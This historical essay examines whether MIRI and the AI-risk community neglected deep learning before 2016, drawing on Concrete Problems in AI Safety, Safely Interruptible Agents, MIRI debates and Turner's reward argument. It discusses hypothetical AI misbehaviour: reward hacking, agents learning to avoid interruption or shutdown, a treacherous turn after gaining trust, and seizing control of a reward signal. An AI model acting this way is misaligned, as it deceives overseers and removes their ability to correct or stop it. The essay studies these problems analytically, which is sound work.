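Amodei worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu, where he helped build a speech recognition system called Deep Speech 2. Baidu's researchers trained a deep network to turn recordings directly into text, using about 12,000 hours of English speech for one version and Mandarin speech for another. When they published the work in December 2015, the English version was about as accurate as hired transcribers on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but less accurate on noisy recordings and on most of the accents they tested.

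This was ordinary commercial research, but it influenced later work on safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss systems that perform badly on unfamiliar data with unwarranted confidence. They mention that some of them had seen this while training speech recognition systems. One of them, evidently Amodei, had also found that training a system on several kinds of speech helped it cope with new kinds.

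Olah studied trained networks at Google. In June 2015 he, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka showed what a network had learned by using its training procedure to adjust a picture instead of the network's weights. They started with random noise, computed how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for, say, "banana", and changed the pixels to raise that score. After many steps, something like a banana appeared. When they did this for "dumbbell", the pictures always included part of a muscular arm. Presumably few of the training pictures showed a dumbbell without someone holding it, so the network had learned to treat the arm as part of the object.

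Olah's work is closer in content to later safety research than the other work described here, because it exposed a mistake that testing the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs might never have revealed. The three researchers presented it as a way to understand and improve networks, and as a possible tool for artists. They didn't connect it with catastrophic risk.

Amodei and Olah were clearly interested in AI safety by June 2016, when "Concrete Problems" appeared, but that doesn't establish whether they were interested in 2015. The paper mentions earlier informal writing about the safety of AI systems by only two of its six authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano.

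### A grant for predicting a network's errors

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation closely allied with the AI risk community, awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk. About $120,000 went to Fuxin Li, a computer vision researcher then at Georgia Tech, for a project on recognizing when a deep network will be wrong. The project had a stated safety purpose.

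Li was an academic who specialised in computer vision and had no obvious ties to MIRI or LessWrong. Crediting the community with his project therefore means counting funding research as a way of doing it. That is reasonable up to a point, since a group that funds work on deep networks isn't ignoring them. But most of the projects weren't due to start until September 2015, four months before the end of the year, and Li's grant was less than 2% of the total.

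The institute had done little to encourage applicants to study neural networks. Its guide for them, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, covers topics from unemployment to autonomous weapons. Its discussion of how engineers could verify that a learning system will behave as intended says only that "some work has been done" on neural network applications. The guide credits MIRI's technical agenda as a source, and its acknowledgments include Evans, Soares and Yudkowsky.

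Another person it thanks, Victoria Krakovna, co-founded the institute. In June 2016, shortly after the cut-off, she and Finale Doshi-Velez published experiments on making recurrent networks easier to interpret. They trained networks on text and combined them with a simpler statistical model whose states a person can inspect. Krakovna was clearly concerned about AI risk and was much closer to the community than Li was, so she would be one of the best counterexamples if the cut-off were the end of 2016.

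| Case | Deep networks before 2016? | Worried about AI risk then? | In the community then? | Did the work bear on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Yes, he trained several kinds | Yes | Loosely | No |
| Shane Legg | Yes, as co-author of the Atari paper | Yes | Only as an ally | No |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, for speech recognition | Unclear before 2016 | Doubtful | Only later, through what he learned |
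| Chris Olah | Yes, he visualized trained networks | Unclear before 2016 | Doubtful | Yes, though not presented that way |
| Fuxin Li | Yes, with a grant from 2015 | Unclear | No, but an ally paid for the work | Yes |
| Victoria Krakovna | No, published in June 2016 | Yes | Yes, as an ally | Yes |

### Does DeepMind count?

Whether to count Legg depends on how one defines the AI risk research community. The same is true of DeepMind as a whole, which had published dozens of papers on deep learning by the end of 2015.

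There is a case for including all of DeepMind's staff. The company had an early link with Yudkowsky, and its founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling it to Google in 2014. Laurent Orseau, who had worked on the delusion box, also joined DeepMind, and in 2016 he published a safety paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute.

But contemporaries generally described DeepMind as a separate group. An announcement of Orseau and Armstrong's paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, described Oxford academics as "teaming up with" Google DeepMind. When MIRI appealed for donations in autumn 2016, it cited Legg, Hinton, Sutskever and Schmidhuber as outside support, listing them among leading AI researchers who had expressed concern about general AI. If expressing concern were enough for membership, the group accused of neglecting deep learning would include several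 of the people who created it.

Counting individuals by what they did with the community makes more sense than counting employers. By that standard, Legg is a fairly strong candidate for an ally, but most of his 18 co-authors and most of DeepMind's other researchers are not. The Atari paper is then a single exception, though a very important one. Even so, the stronger charge holds, but it seems rather unfair to suggest that the community had no contact with the best deep learning research.

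Counting all of DeepMind as part of the community would rebut the charge that the community neglected deep learning. It would also mean that the community had done a great deal to advance deep learning, with almost none of that effort going into safety.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Three works from 2016 often come up in this argument although they miss an end-2015 cut-off. The best known is "Concrete Problems". Amodei and colleagues discuss accidents, which they define as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

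- It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route (side effects).
- It covers a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking).
- It can't ask about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It carries habits from a factory floor into an office (distributional shift).

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reports no training of neural networks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a survey that sorts 170 papers into a taxonomy. The original paper does suggest experiments for each problem. For distributional shift, for example, researchers would train a leading speech system on a standard set of recordings and then test it on noisy and accented speech. The aim would be a system that accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong, even when it transcribes badly.

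Some of the paper's reasoning resembles the theorists' work, in that Amodei and colleagues found faults in possible methods without running experiments. To prevent side effects, one might penalize a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and the state in which it started. But the robot would then also resist changes it didn't cause, including the actions of other people. One could instead compare the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance if the robot is holding a heavy box. Penalizing "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions can convey to its surroundings, doesn't work either. A button that cuts the power to a million houses offers only two choices, so it counts as one bit of influence.

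"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more useful as testimony. It says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied safety "at a more philosophical level", and that "to date, they have not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". The second remark may also cover the Future of Humanity Institute, which the paper had just discussed. That remark is close to the stronger charge, and it came years before the current dispute from people who took the risks seriously, including Christiano, who had worked with MIRI.

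### A robot that doesn't mind being interrupted

On 1 June 2016, MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* announced Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction from its operators. Armstrong was also affiliated with MIRI, which counted the paper among its publications.

Orseau and Armstrong begin *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes then earns about 0.5 on average. Because of these shutdowns, the robot learns to stay indoors, although its makers wanted it to favor carrying boxes.

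Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari network, updates its estimate for the last action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. If a person forces the agent to do something unrewarding, Sarsa gives the situation a low value, whereas Q-learning still values it by the best available action.

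Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also follow a route that pays 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but passes through a place where people may interrupt it. An interrupted step pays nothing. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the route is worth at most

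1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

even if nobody ever interrupts the agent again. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays put and avoids them. Q-learning eventually learns that the route is worth 2. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa can learn this too, after a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action that the agent would have chosen for itself rather than the one it was forced to take.

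The guarantee holds only in the limit. It requires a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, and their probability has to rise slowly towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a somewhat weaker result for an idealized agent that no computer could run. Because AIXI may explore too little to find the best behaviour, they instead adapted a related agent that explores at random.

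Orseau and Armstrong trained no networks and ran no experiments. Their theorem concerns Q-learning, which the Atari network also used, but the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a network, changing one weight alters the estimates for many situations at once, and the convergence results that the proof relies on no longer apply. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether their approach would work for policy search, another common way to train networks by reinforcement, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly.

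### What became of MIRI's machine learning agenda

In the same 2016 appeal, MIRI reported having seven technical researchers, so the half assigned to machine learning was three or four people. It said the new agenda was meant for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which general AI might arrive soon and would be hardly more principled than modern deep learning.

Taylor and colleagues engaged with the deep learning literature. They noted that neural networks are often far too confident in their classifications, and cited recent work on measuring a network's uncertainty. They also retold a well-known parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. They wanted a system that would detect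 that its training pictures fitted both explanations and ask a person which was right. Their other topics included imitating people, limiting an AI's impact, and removing its incentives to deceive its operators.

They had in mind guarantees much stricter than deep learning could meet, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." In a talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor discussed "knows what it knows" learning, a method that aims at such guarantees. For each new case, the learner must either give an answer within a small margin of the truth or output "I don't know" and receive an example of the right answer. It fails if it ever gives an answer outside the margin. Learners can succeed with high probability, without requesting too many examples, if they have only a few hypotheses or a simple linear model and the truth is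 among their hypotheses, but neither condition is realistic for a deep network.

Taylor's own work tried to relax the second condition. Suppose that P is the right prior probability distribution over possible answers and Q is the one the machine has. She assumed that for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every possible answer f,

so that the machine never underrates an answer by more than a factor of k. Early results suggested that a learner could then perform well while avoiding catastrophic mistakes in some settings. This was learning theory aimed at the problems of deep learning, and it didn't involve training a network.

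The project didn't last long. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left within a year of its publication. In its fundraiser that December, MIRI (2017) listed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", one of the four branches of its older theoretical programme. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirmed that it had reduced its focus on the agenda. MIRI still considered the problems highly important but had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research. One outside assessment for donors, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, concluded that the turn towards machine learning had been smaller in practice than MIRI's announcement suggested. It didn't criticise MIRI for this, because its author had thought the turn was a mistake.

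MIRI began more practical work in 2017, under a different programme. It hired software engineers to help run experiments and was particularly interested in candidates with machine learning experience. But from early 2017 it kept many of its results private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the engineers' work involved neural networks.

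## Reasons given for staying with theory

MIRI's researchers publicly explained why they worked on theory while deep learning was taking over AI. Nate Soares gave the fullest explanation in a July 2015 fundraising post about MIRI's approach. He argued that nobody could solve certain AI problems even with unlimited computing power, and that deep learning didn't help with these because it only made practical what people already knew how to do in principle. He wrote that in earlier fields, people had understood a problem in principle before they could build anything reliable. He concluded that work on the unsolved problems would be useful whatever kind of AI engineers ended up building.

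To find such problems, Soares and his colleagues asked what they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". They kept only the problems that were tractable, meaning people could already do productive mathematical research on them; uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to deal with them; and critical, meaning people couldn't safely leave them for a machine to solve. Soares thought these filters were usually uncontroversial, but the requirement of mathematical research largely decides in advance that the work will be theoretical, because it excludes any problem that only experiments could advance.

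### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares's main example is a program that makes as much diamond as possible. The programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection and some robotic factories. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is far simpler than human welfare, yet nobody knew how to write the program.

A diamond maker would have to model the world, predict what would happen under various plans, and pick the plan with the best outcome. AIXI uses programs as models but never examines their internals. An agent that maximizes reward doesn't need to, because the reward is one of the programs' outputs. The amount of diamond in the world is not an output, so the diamond maker would have to find whatever represents carbon atoms inside its model and count the ones with the right bonds.

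A program built to make diamond would need to keep recognizing it as its model of the world changed. The program might start with a model in which atoms are the smallest things there are, and later learn about protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model might have nothing labeled "carbon", so the program would need another way to identify diamond. Its makers could avoid this problem by pressing a reward button whenever the program seemed to be making diamond, but the program would then be pursuing button presses instead of diamond.

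Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer who expected AI to resemble the brain, doubted that Soares had simplified anything. Commenting on MIRI's post, he argued that "diamond" is a pattern in human minds, so the programmer would have to transfer a large part of a human's model of the world into the machine, and anyone who could do that might as well give it a better goal. He thought the way children develop was an easier approach. In his view, human DNA has no room for a complete set of adult values, so a child starts with a small model of the world and simple wants, and extends both together.

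The commenter Kaj Sotala blamed such puzzles on the assumption of unlimited computation. A machine with limited computation would have to keep its goals consistent across several rough models. He expected that anyone building general AI would have to solve this problem just to get a working system, and he thought experimental machine learning was the best way to solve it. If he was right, the diamond problem was not neglected, because AI developers would have to work on it anyway.

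In October 2013, Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt this kind of optimism. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion in which he and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, defended its plans to three friendly critics: Amodei, Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice them, whereas a machine with the wrong goals may predict everything perfectly. With values, he said, "reality doesn't bite back". Commercial researchers would therefore have a strong incentive to make a machine's models agree with one another, but a weaker one to make its goals refer to the right things in those models. Sotala's objection thus answers perhaps half of the diamond problem.

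### Where deep learning fitted in

Soares thought most AI researchers were looking for practical ways to do things that brute force could do in principle. Given enough computing power, a program could learn to label photographs by trying every labelling rule up to a certain length and keeping the ones that worked. Deep learning finds a good enough rule without trying them all. Soares called it "a very powerful and exciting tool" for such problems. He thought these problems mattered a great deal for making AI more capable, but less for making it safe.

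This is a reasonable description of what deep learning achieves, but it leaves out a source of danger. Many rules can fit the same data, and no one can tell from the brute-force solution which one a trained network has learned. A commenter on MIRI's post made a similar point in reply to Cannell, writing that people understood the learning methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods found, and that safety depended on the solutions.

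Soares partly agreed. He complained that researchers were advancing deep networks without a solid understanding of what went on inside them, and he used an experiment from 2002 to show why that was risky. Bird and Layzell had used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the program's designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using capacitors as a human engineer would have. Soares pointed out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio waves.

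Soares concluded that testing was essential but that designers also needed to understand the search process. However, Bird and Layzell discovered the radio by running their program on a real board. It is hard to imagine a general theory of search that would have predicted it, so the example supports experimenters about as well as it supports Soares.

### Chess before chess programs

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hidden inside a famous chess-playing machine. He was right about the machine, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because one move doesn't necessarily follow from another. Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly. The program lists every possible continuation of the game and gives each final position a score, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards from these scores, taking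 the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

No computer can search every possible game from the opening position, since Shannon estimated that there are around 10^120 of them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in the 1990s, searched only part of the tree and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped. But it was recognizably an approximation of Shannon's procedure. Soares thought that someone with only Poe's understanding would not have been ready to start writing Deep Blue. Likewise, a person who can't say how to solve a problem with an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing an important concept.

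Like Taylor, Soares cited Alan Turing, along with Alonzo Church and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These are good examples, but they are all successes. Soares did not count theories that never found a use, or technologies that worked before anyone understood them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits their efficiency, though their boilers often exploded, which arguably supports Soares's case. Gamblers and insurers also used probability long before Kolmogorov.

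Chess is also an unusually easy case. Its rules are exact and everyone agrees on who has won, so Shannon knew what a perfect solution would be before he looked for one. Nobody can yet define a perfect solution to the problem of making an AI do what people want. Soares could answer that this is why the theory is necessary, since he wrote that researchers can't be sure what the problem is without a formal understanding of it. But the chess precedent shows only that theory helps once a problem is clear, not that mathematics is the best way to make it clear.

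### Testing a hundred childlike AIs

Cannell's broader objection was that real intelligence consists of approximations, and that people can only find out how well an approximation works by trying it. He compared machine learning to computer graphics. A graphics system combines a few simple principles with many special tricks for things such as water, smoke and distant objects. The trade-offs are too complicated for engineers to prove that a new trick is better than an old one, so they run it and look at the result.

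Cannell thought researchers could also approach safety through experiments. They could begin with a population of about a hundred childlike AIs, test how they behaved, and keep the safest designs as the population became larger and more intelligent. This would not guarantee safety, but researchers could make the population safer on the whole and learn how its behaviour changed with scale. Cannell accepted that nobody could run such experiments on general AI in 2015 and that there might be little time for them later. To that extent, he wrote, theory that could lead practice would be useful.

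Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions either, and that he strongly expected the answer to involve a lot of statistical modelling. Another commenter warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has gained people's trust and has a nearly foolproof plan. Selecting the best-behaved designs would not remove such an AI, and might even favour it.

Yudkowsky had made a more general case against relying on tests in the 2013 conversation. He accepted that if someone draws 1,000 balls from a well-mixed barrel and finds no bad ones, the chance that the next is bad is less than one in a thousand. (Laplace's standard rule for such cases gives 1 in 1,002.) But this reasoning works only if the next ball comes from the same barrel, and an AI that becomes far more capable faces choices that it never faced during testing.

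Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy in 10,000 trials because it has no other way to make them smile. Its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Later it learns to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that relied on something so superficial would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had fully understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that only its programmers were mistaken.

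That is a good argument against treating tests as proof, but it doesn't show that pure theory would do better. The programmers were mistaken about what was happening inside the machine. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's internals transparent was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin" of their disagreement. Proving theorems about AIXI could not settle how transparent a trained network can be. Researchers had to look inside trained networks, as Olah and his colleagues did at Google less than two years later.

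Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion, though he was thinking of more advanced AI than anyone had in 2013. He agreed that the philosophical problems were extremely hard, and so wanted to wait for "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky compared this approach to building a theorem-proving program without knowing how an ideal one would work given infinite computing power. He expected it to produce improvised fixes that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around.

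### "Just a big neural net"

Soares's best reply to Cannell drew on the history of expert systems, programs from the 1970s that reasoned from hand-entered facts using many improvised rules. Their makers could have said that the world is uncertain, exact answers are impossible, and they would always need complicated heuristics. Soares argued that they would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which include the Bayesian networks that Yudkowsky had praised in 2008.

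A medical program that deals with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as symptoms and diseases, needs a table of about a million numbers to record the probability of every combination. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a graphical model needs no more than 160 numbers. It also follows the laws of probability exactly, which the improvised rules did not. Soares believed that AI was still missing several ideas as important as this one.

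Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems quickly in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems dominated robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and much else for decades. This was an exaggeration, since speech recognition had long relied on hidden Markov models, a simple kind of graphical model. But he was right that neural networks were now displacing the older systems much more widely. He added that a trained network was more complicated than the hand-built system it replaced, but people had to write far less code because training produced the complexity automatically.

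Soares then asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build general AI. Soares expected the programmer to be able to explain how the system built its models of the world and to go step by step through how it discovered general relativity. He asked whether Cannell thought the programmer would instead say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell's answer was somewhere in between. He expected the programmer to have used various neural networks, many of them like parts of the brain, and to have "pretty detailed knowledge" of what their circuits were doing.

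The question points to a weakness in the claim that theory would be useful whatever the architecture. An engineer who designs each part of an AI can use a theory of good world models when designing the part that models the world, but one who trains a single large network has no such part to design. The theory might still help with choosing a training method or recognizing what the network has learned, but somebody would have to work out how to apply it, and they would need to know a good deal about networks to do so. Ten years later, Soares and Yudkowsky described AIs in their book as grown rather than crafted, which is much closer to the alternative Soares had offered Cannell than to Soares's own answer.

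### Twenty per cent, then ten

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant. His earlier paper on value learners had been pure theory, but that year he quantified his doubts about the part of MIRI's research known as "highly reliable agent design". This research aimed at a complete and principled account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. It covered questions such as how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

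Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this work. The version he found most convincing was that people will at some point be unable to correct an advanced AI, that even small design mistakes could then be catastrophic, and that designers who lack a satisfactory account of reasoning will make many mistakes. Dewey agreed with much of this, but he gave only about a 20% chance that the research, if it reached maturity while people did little other safety work, would significantly help researchers build safe AI by the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after accounting for other safety research.

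His main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design, predict or repair a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction seemed the most likely candidates, but neither had led to such uses. Two accomplished machine learning researchers did tell him that AIXI had inspired them. He thought one might be able to describe a recurrent network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network might fail. He was especially doubtful about applications to AI developed soon, because such AI would probably resemble existing machine learning.

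Dewey also thought that good basic science would have attracted more support from AI researchers. His foundation had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were unfavourable overall. He took seriously the possibility that MIRI's unusual style had put the reviewers off, but several had clearly understood the papers, and some had found one paper novel and impressive. MIRI's work on specifying values and on AI that accepts correction had attracted more interest.

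The drop from 20% to 10% came from an alternative Dewey found more promising: training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Following an argument of Christiano's, he thought such a system wouldn't have to understand people perfectly, because even a rough idea of what they want would be enough for it to know not to kill them and to ask when in doubt. He admitted that little research had tested this.

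Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of the value of theory, since it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also cited the programming language C as a case where an early choice caused lasting trouble. In the 1970s, its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and this seemingly minor decision was still causing security holes decades later.

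Even an estimated 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe made MIRI's research well worth doing. Dewey thought that few other people would do or fund it if MIRI stopped. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep the approach going and find out whether it was better than it looked.

### How neural networks looked at the time

The essayist Gwern Branwen recalled in 2023 how "astonishingly unimpressive" neural networks had been in 2008, when Yudkowsky was criticizing them. Gwern had been interested in them because human brains are networks, so networks must somehow be capable of general intelligence. But even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work energetically, had little better to show than networks that read handwritten digits. Gwern thought that nearly everyone except Legg had misjudged when deep learning would take off. Legg expected human-level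 AI in the mid-2020s, but he relied partly on discoveries about the brain that later proved unimportant.

Another commenter remembered things a little differently. In 2007 Hinton gave a talk at Google about a network that compressed each handwritten character into a layer of a few dozen units and learned to reconstruct the character from them. This stage needed no labels, so the network could learn from huge amounts of data. To this commenter, it felt like the first real leap in decades. But the commenter was also writing after the fact, and a program that read handwriting well was still a long way from general AI.

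Krueger's experience suggests that the evidence had changed by late 2012. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that he had been excited to hear about machine learning as a student, but had found it to "basically be glorified statistics". In Hinton's course he saw a network generate text one letter at a time. The text rambled, but it contained plausible made-up words. He also came away with an explanation of why deep networks worked. They learned their own ways of representing data, built complicated features out of simpler ones, and used a separate unit for each attribute instead of one for each combination, so 20 yes-or-no attributes would take 20 units instead of about a million.

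Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he realized in 2012 that deep learning might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. People tend to remember their earlier views as more accurate than they were, but his move to Montreal supports his account. He was a beginner following a free online course, and anyone in the early AI risk community could have watched the same lectures.

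However, better information did not guarantee good predictions. Around August 2015, one commenter on MIRI's post clearly knew the machine learning literature and scolded LessWrong for neglecting it. The same commenter wrote that nobody sincerely believed deep networks were about to produce superintelligence. Ten years later, a reader replied that this claim had become "deeply ironic".

### What MIRI expected in 2013

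It would be unfair to blame MIRI for not foreseeing in 2008 what hardly anyone foresaw. The 2013 conversation is better evidence because it took place a year after the ImageNet result and shows what MIRI's leaders believed and what informed critics told them.

Muehlhauser said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow techniques. MIRI was not working on that kind of system because he thought safe general AI would need a very different design. He compared it to autopilot software, whose engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain behaviour, even if another would be quicker to build.

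Yudkowsky took the same view. He was "basically happy" to use statistical learning as a component of a safe AI, for example to recognize objects. He thought it hopeless to take a finished system that others had built without regard to safety and make it safe afterwards. In his earlier paper on global risk, he had imagined researchers with many mature techniques that could produce a dangerous AI, but who would have to redo 30 years of work to build a safe one.

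MIRI's leaders chose theory because they wanted to develop an alternative to machine learning, not because they expected logic-based AI to win. They thought it quite likely that machine learning would produce advanced AI first, which raised the question of how their work could help if somebody else finished before them. Karnofsky said that the problem was too big for MIRI's team and needed a large academic field. Muehlhauser agreed that it was reasonable to ask how a non-profit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky said that he didn't really think in those terms and simply tried to direct resources at the problem itself. His answer was honest, but it left the question open, which was a large gap in the plan.

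Yudkowsky also knew less about machine learning than his general position required. He said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt corrected him, saying that "neural networks are the hottest thing around." Yudkowsky then distinguished them from deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that he thought easier to inspect, and Steinhardt told him that these were neural networks under a new name. When Steinhardt described programs that infer a driver's goals by watching him drive, Yudkowsky said he had not heard of that as a kind of reinforcement learning, although Ng and Russell had published their algorithms for it 13 years earlier.

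This second gap matters because MIRI chose problems partly by whether anyone else was likely to work on them. Yudkowsky had just predicted that in 30 years there would still be nobody working on ways for a machine to acquire its goals. He was right that the driving programs were limited, since their designers had to supply the possible goals in advance. But he was in a poor position to judge whether a line of research would grow if he hadn't heard of it.

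The conversation also shows how much convenience influenced MIRI's choice of topics. Much of its mathematics at the time concerned the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an agent will build a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of mathematics can't prove its own soundness, so the agent couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that this might not be a serious obstacle to AI. He valued the problem because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, and he hoped they would learn something from it about machines that modify themselves. Steinhardt was much more interested in how a machine could learn what people want.

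Mathematicians normally start with a problem they can state clearly. Yudkowsky later defended this practice as a way to confront one deep confusion at a time by assuming away the rest. The risk is that researchers keep working on problems with clean mathematics and never return to what they assumed away.

### Neglect or abstention?

In 2015 MIRI stayed out of deep learning mostly by considered choice rather than neglect. Soares described the field accurately, said what he thought it was good for, and explained why his team was working on other things. Neglect played a larger part in 2013, because Yudkowsky's picture of the field was out of date.

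MIRI deliberately chose not to work on deep networks, which answers critics who suggest that nobody there had noticed machine learning. It does not refute the stronger charge that the community did too little work on deep networks, whatever the reason. Whether MIRI was to blame depends on its reasons, which could justify the choice by showing that it was sensible given what people could have known, or only excuse it by showing that the mistake was easy to make.

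Many people misjudged the timing, which is an excuse, but the excuse gets weaker each year after 2012. Critics who fault Yudkowsky for misjudging it in 2008 are mostly relying on hindsight. Steinhardt and Karnofsky did not rely on hindsight, since they raised their objections in 2013.

MIRI's small size is another excuse for its narrow focus. Soares reported in mid-2015 that its research team had only three people, too few to cover a whole field. But this doesn't explain why all three worked on theory. MIRI said that it selected researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, and Muehlhauser had said that one of his reasons for focusing on technical problems was that they appeal to exceptionally clever people. A group that recruits through mathematical puzzles will end up with people who are good at them and would rather not debug neural networks.

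The division of labour comes closer to justifying the focus on theory. Thousands of people were working on machine learning and very few on the theory of safe agents, so the fourth or fifth theorist probably added more than another engineer would have. Even the LessWrong critic of MIRI's hiring thought theory had been a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case the deep learning enthusiasts were wrong. Dewey's conclusion was similar. But this argument justifies one organisation in specialising only if others in the community make different bets, so it can't justify almost everyone making the same bet.

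It also applies better to ordinary deep learning research than to safety research on deep networks, which hardly anybody was doing before 2016. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2013 that the field would keep putting performance first and spend much less effort on understanding how its systems worked. If he was right, others would neglect the study of what happens inside trained networks. That work was uncrowded and arguably critical by MIRI's own criteria, and the main point against it was that it wasn't mathematics.

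## What hands-on work later showed that theory had or had not foreseen

Theory could have replaced hands-on work if its results had predicted how trained networks behave. One early prediction definite enough to check came from Ring and Orseau, who argued in 2011 that a reward-maximizing agent would take control of its own reward signal. Bostrom gave a similar warning in *Superintelligence*. Applying that warning to trained networks assumes that a network trained with reward will try to get reward.

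### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejected the assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward, which he had held while writing his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. He pointed out that reward is a signal that changes a network's weights during training. It strengthens whatever computations the network was running when it did well, and those computations need not represent reward.

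Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that led to the bin, such as spotting rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has never reinforced acting to get the button pressed. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

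Turner argued that selecting for high reward does not have to produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red things just as much as agents that seek reward.

### One training step in numbers

The simplest methods that Turner had in mind, called policy gradient methods, keep a score θ for each action and choose action i with probability pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σe^θⱼ. After the program takes an action and receives reward r, every score changes by

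η · r · (1 − pᵢ) for the action it took, and −η · r · pᵢ for each of the others,

where η is the step size. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and 10. All the scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3, and η is 1. The program happens to try A first and earns 1. A's score rises to 2/3 and the other two fall to −1/3. Since e^(2/3) is about 1.95 and e^(−1/3) about 0.72, A's new probability is 1.95/3.38, or 0.58, and C's is 0.72/3.38, or 0.21.

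| Action | Reward | At the start | After trying A once | After trying A three times | After trying A, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.80 | under 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| C | 10 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.10 | over 0.99 |

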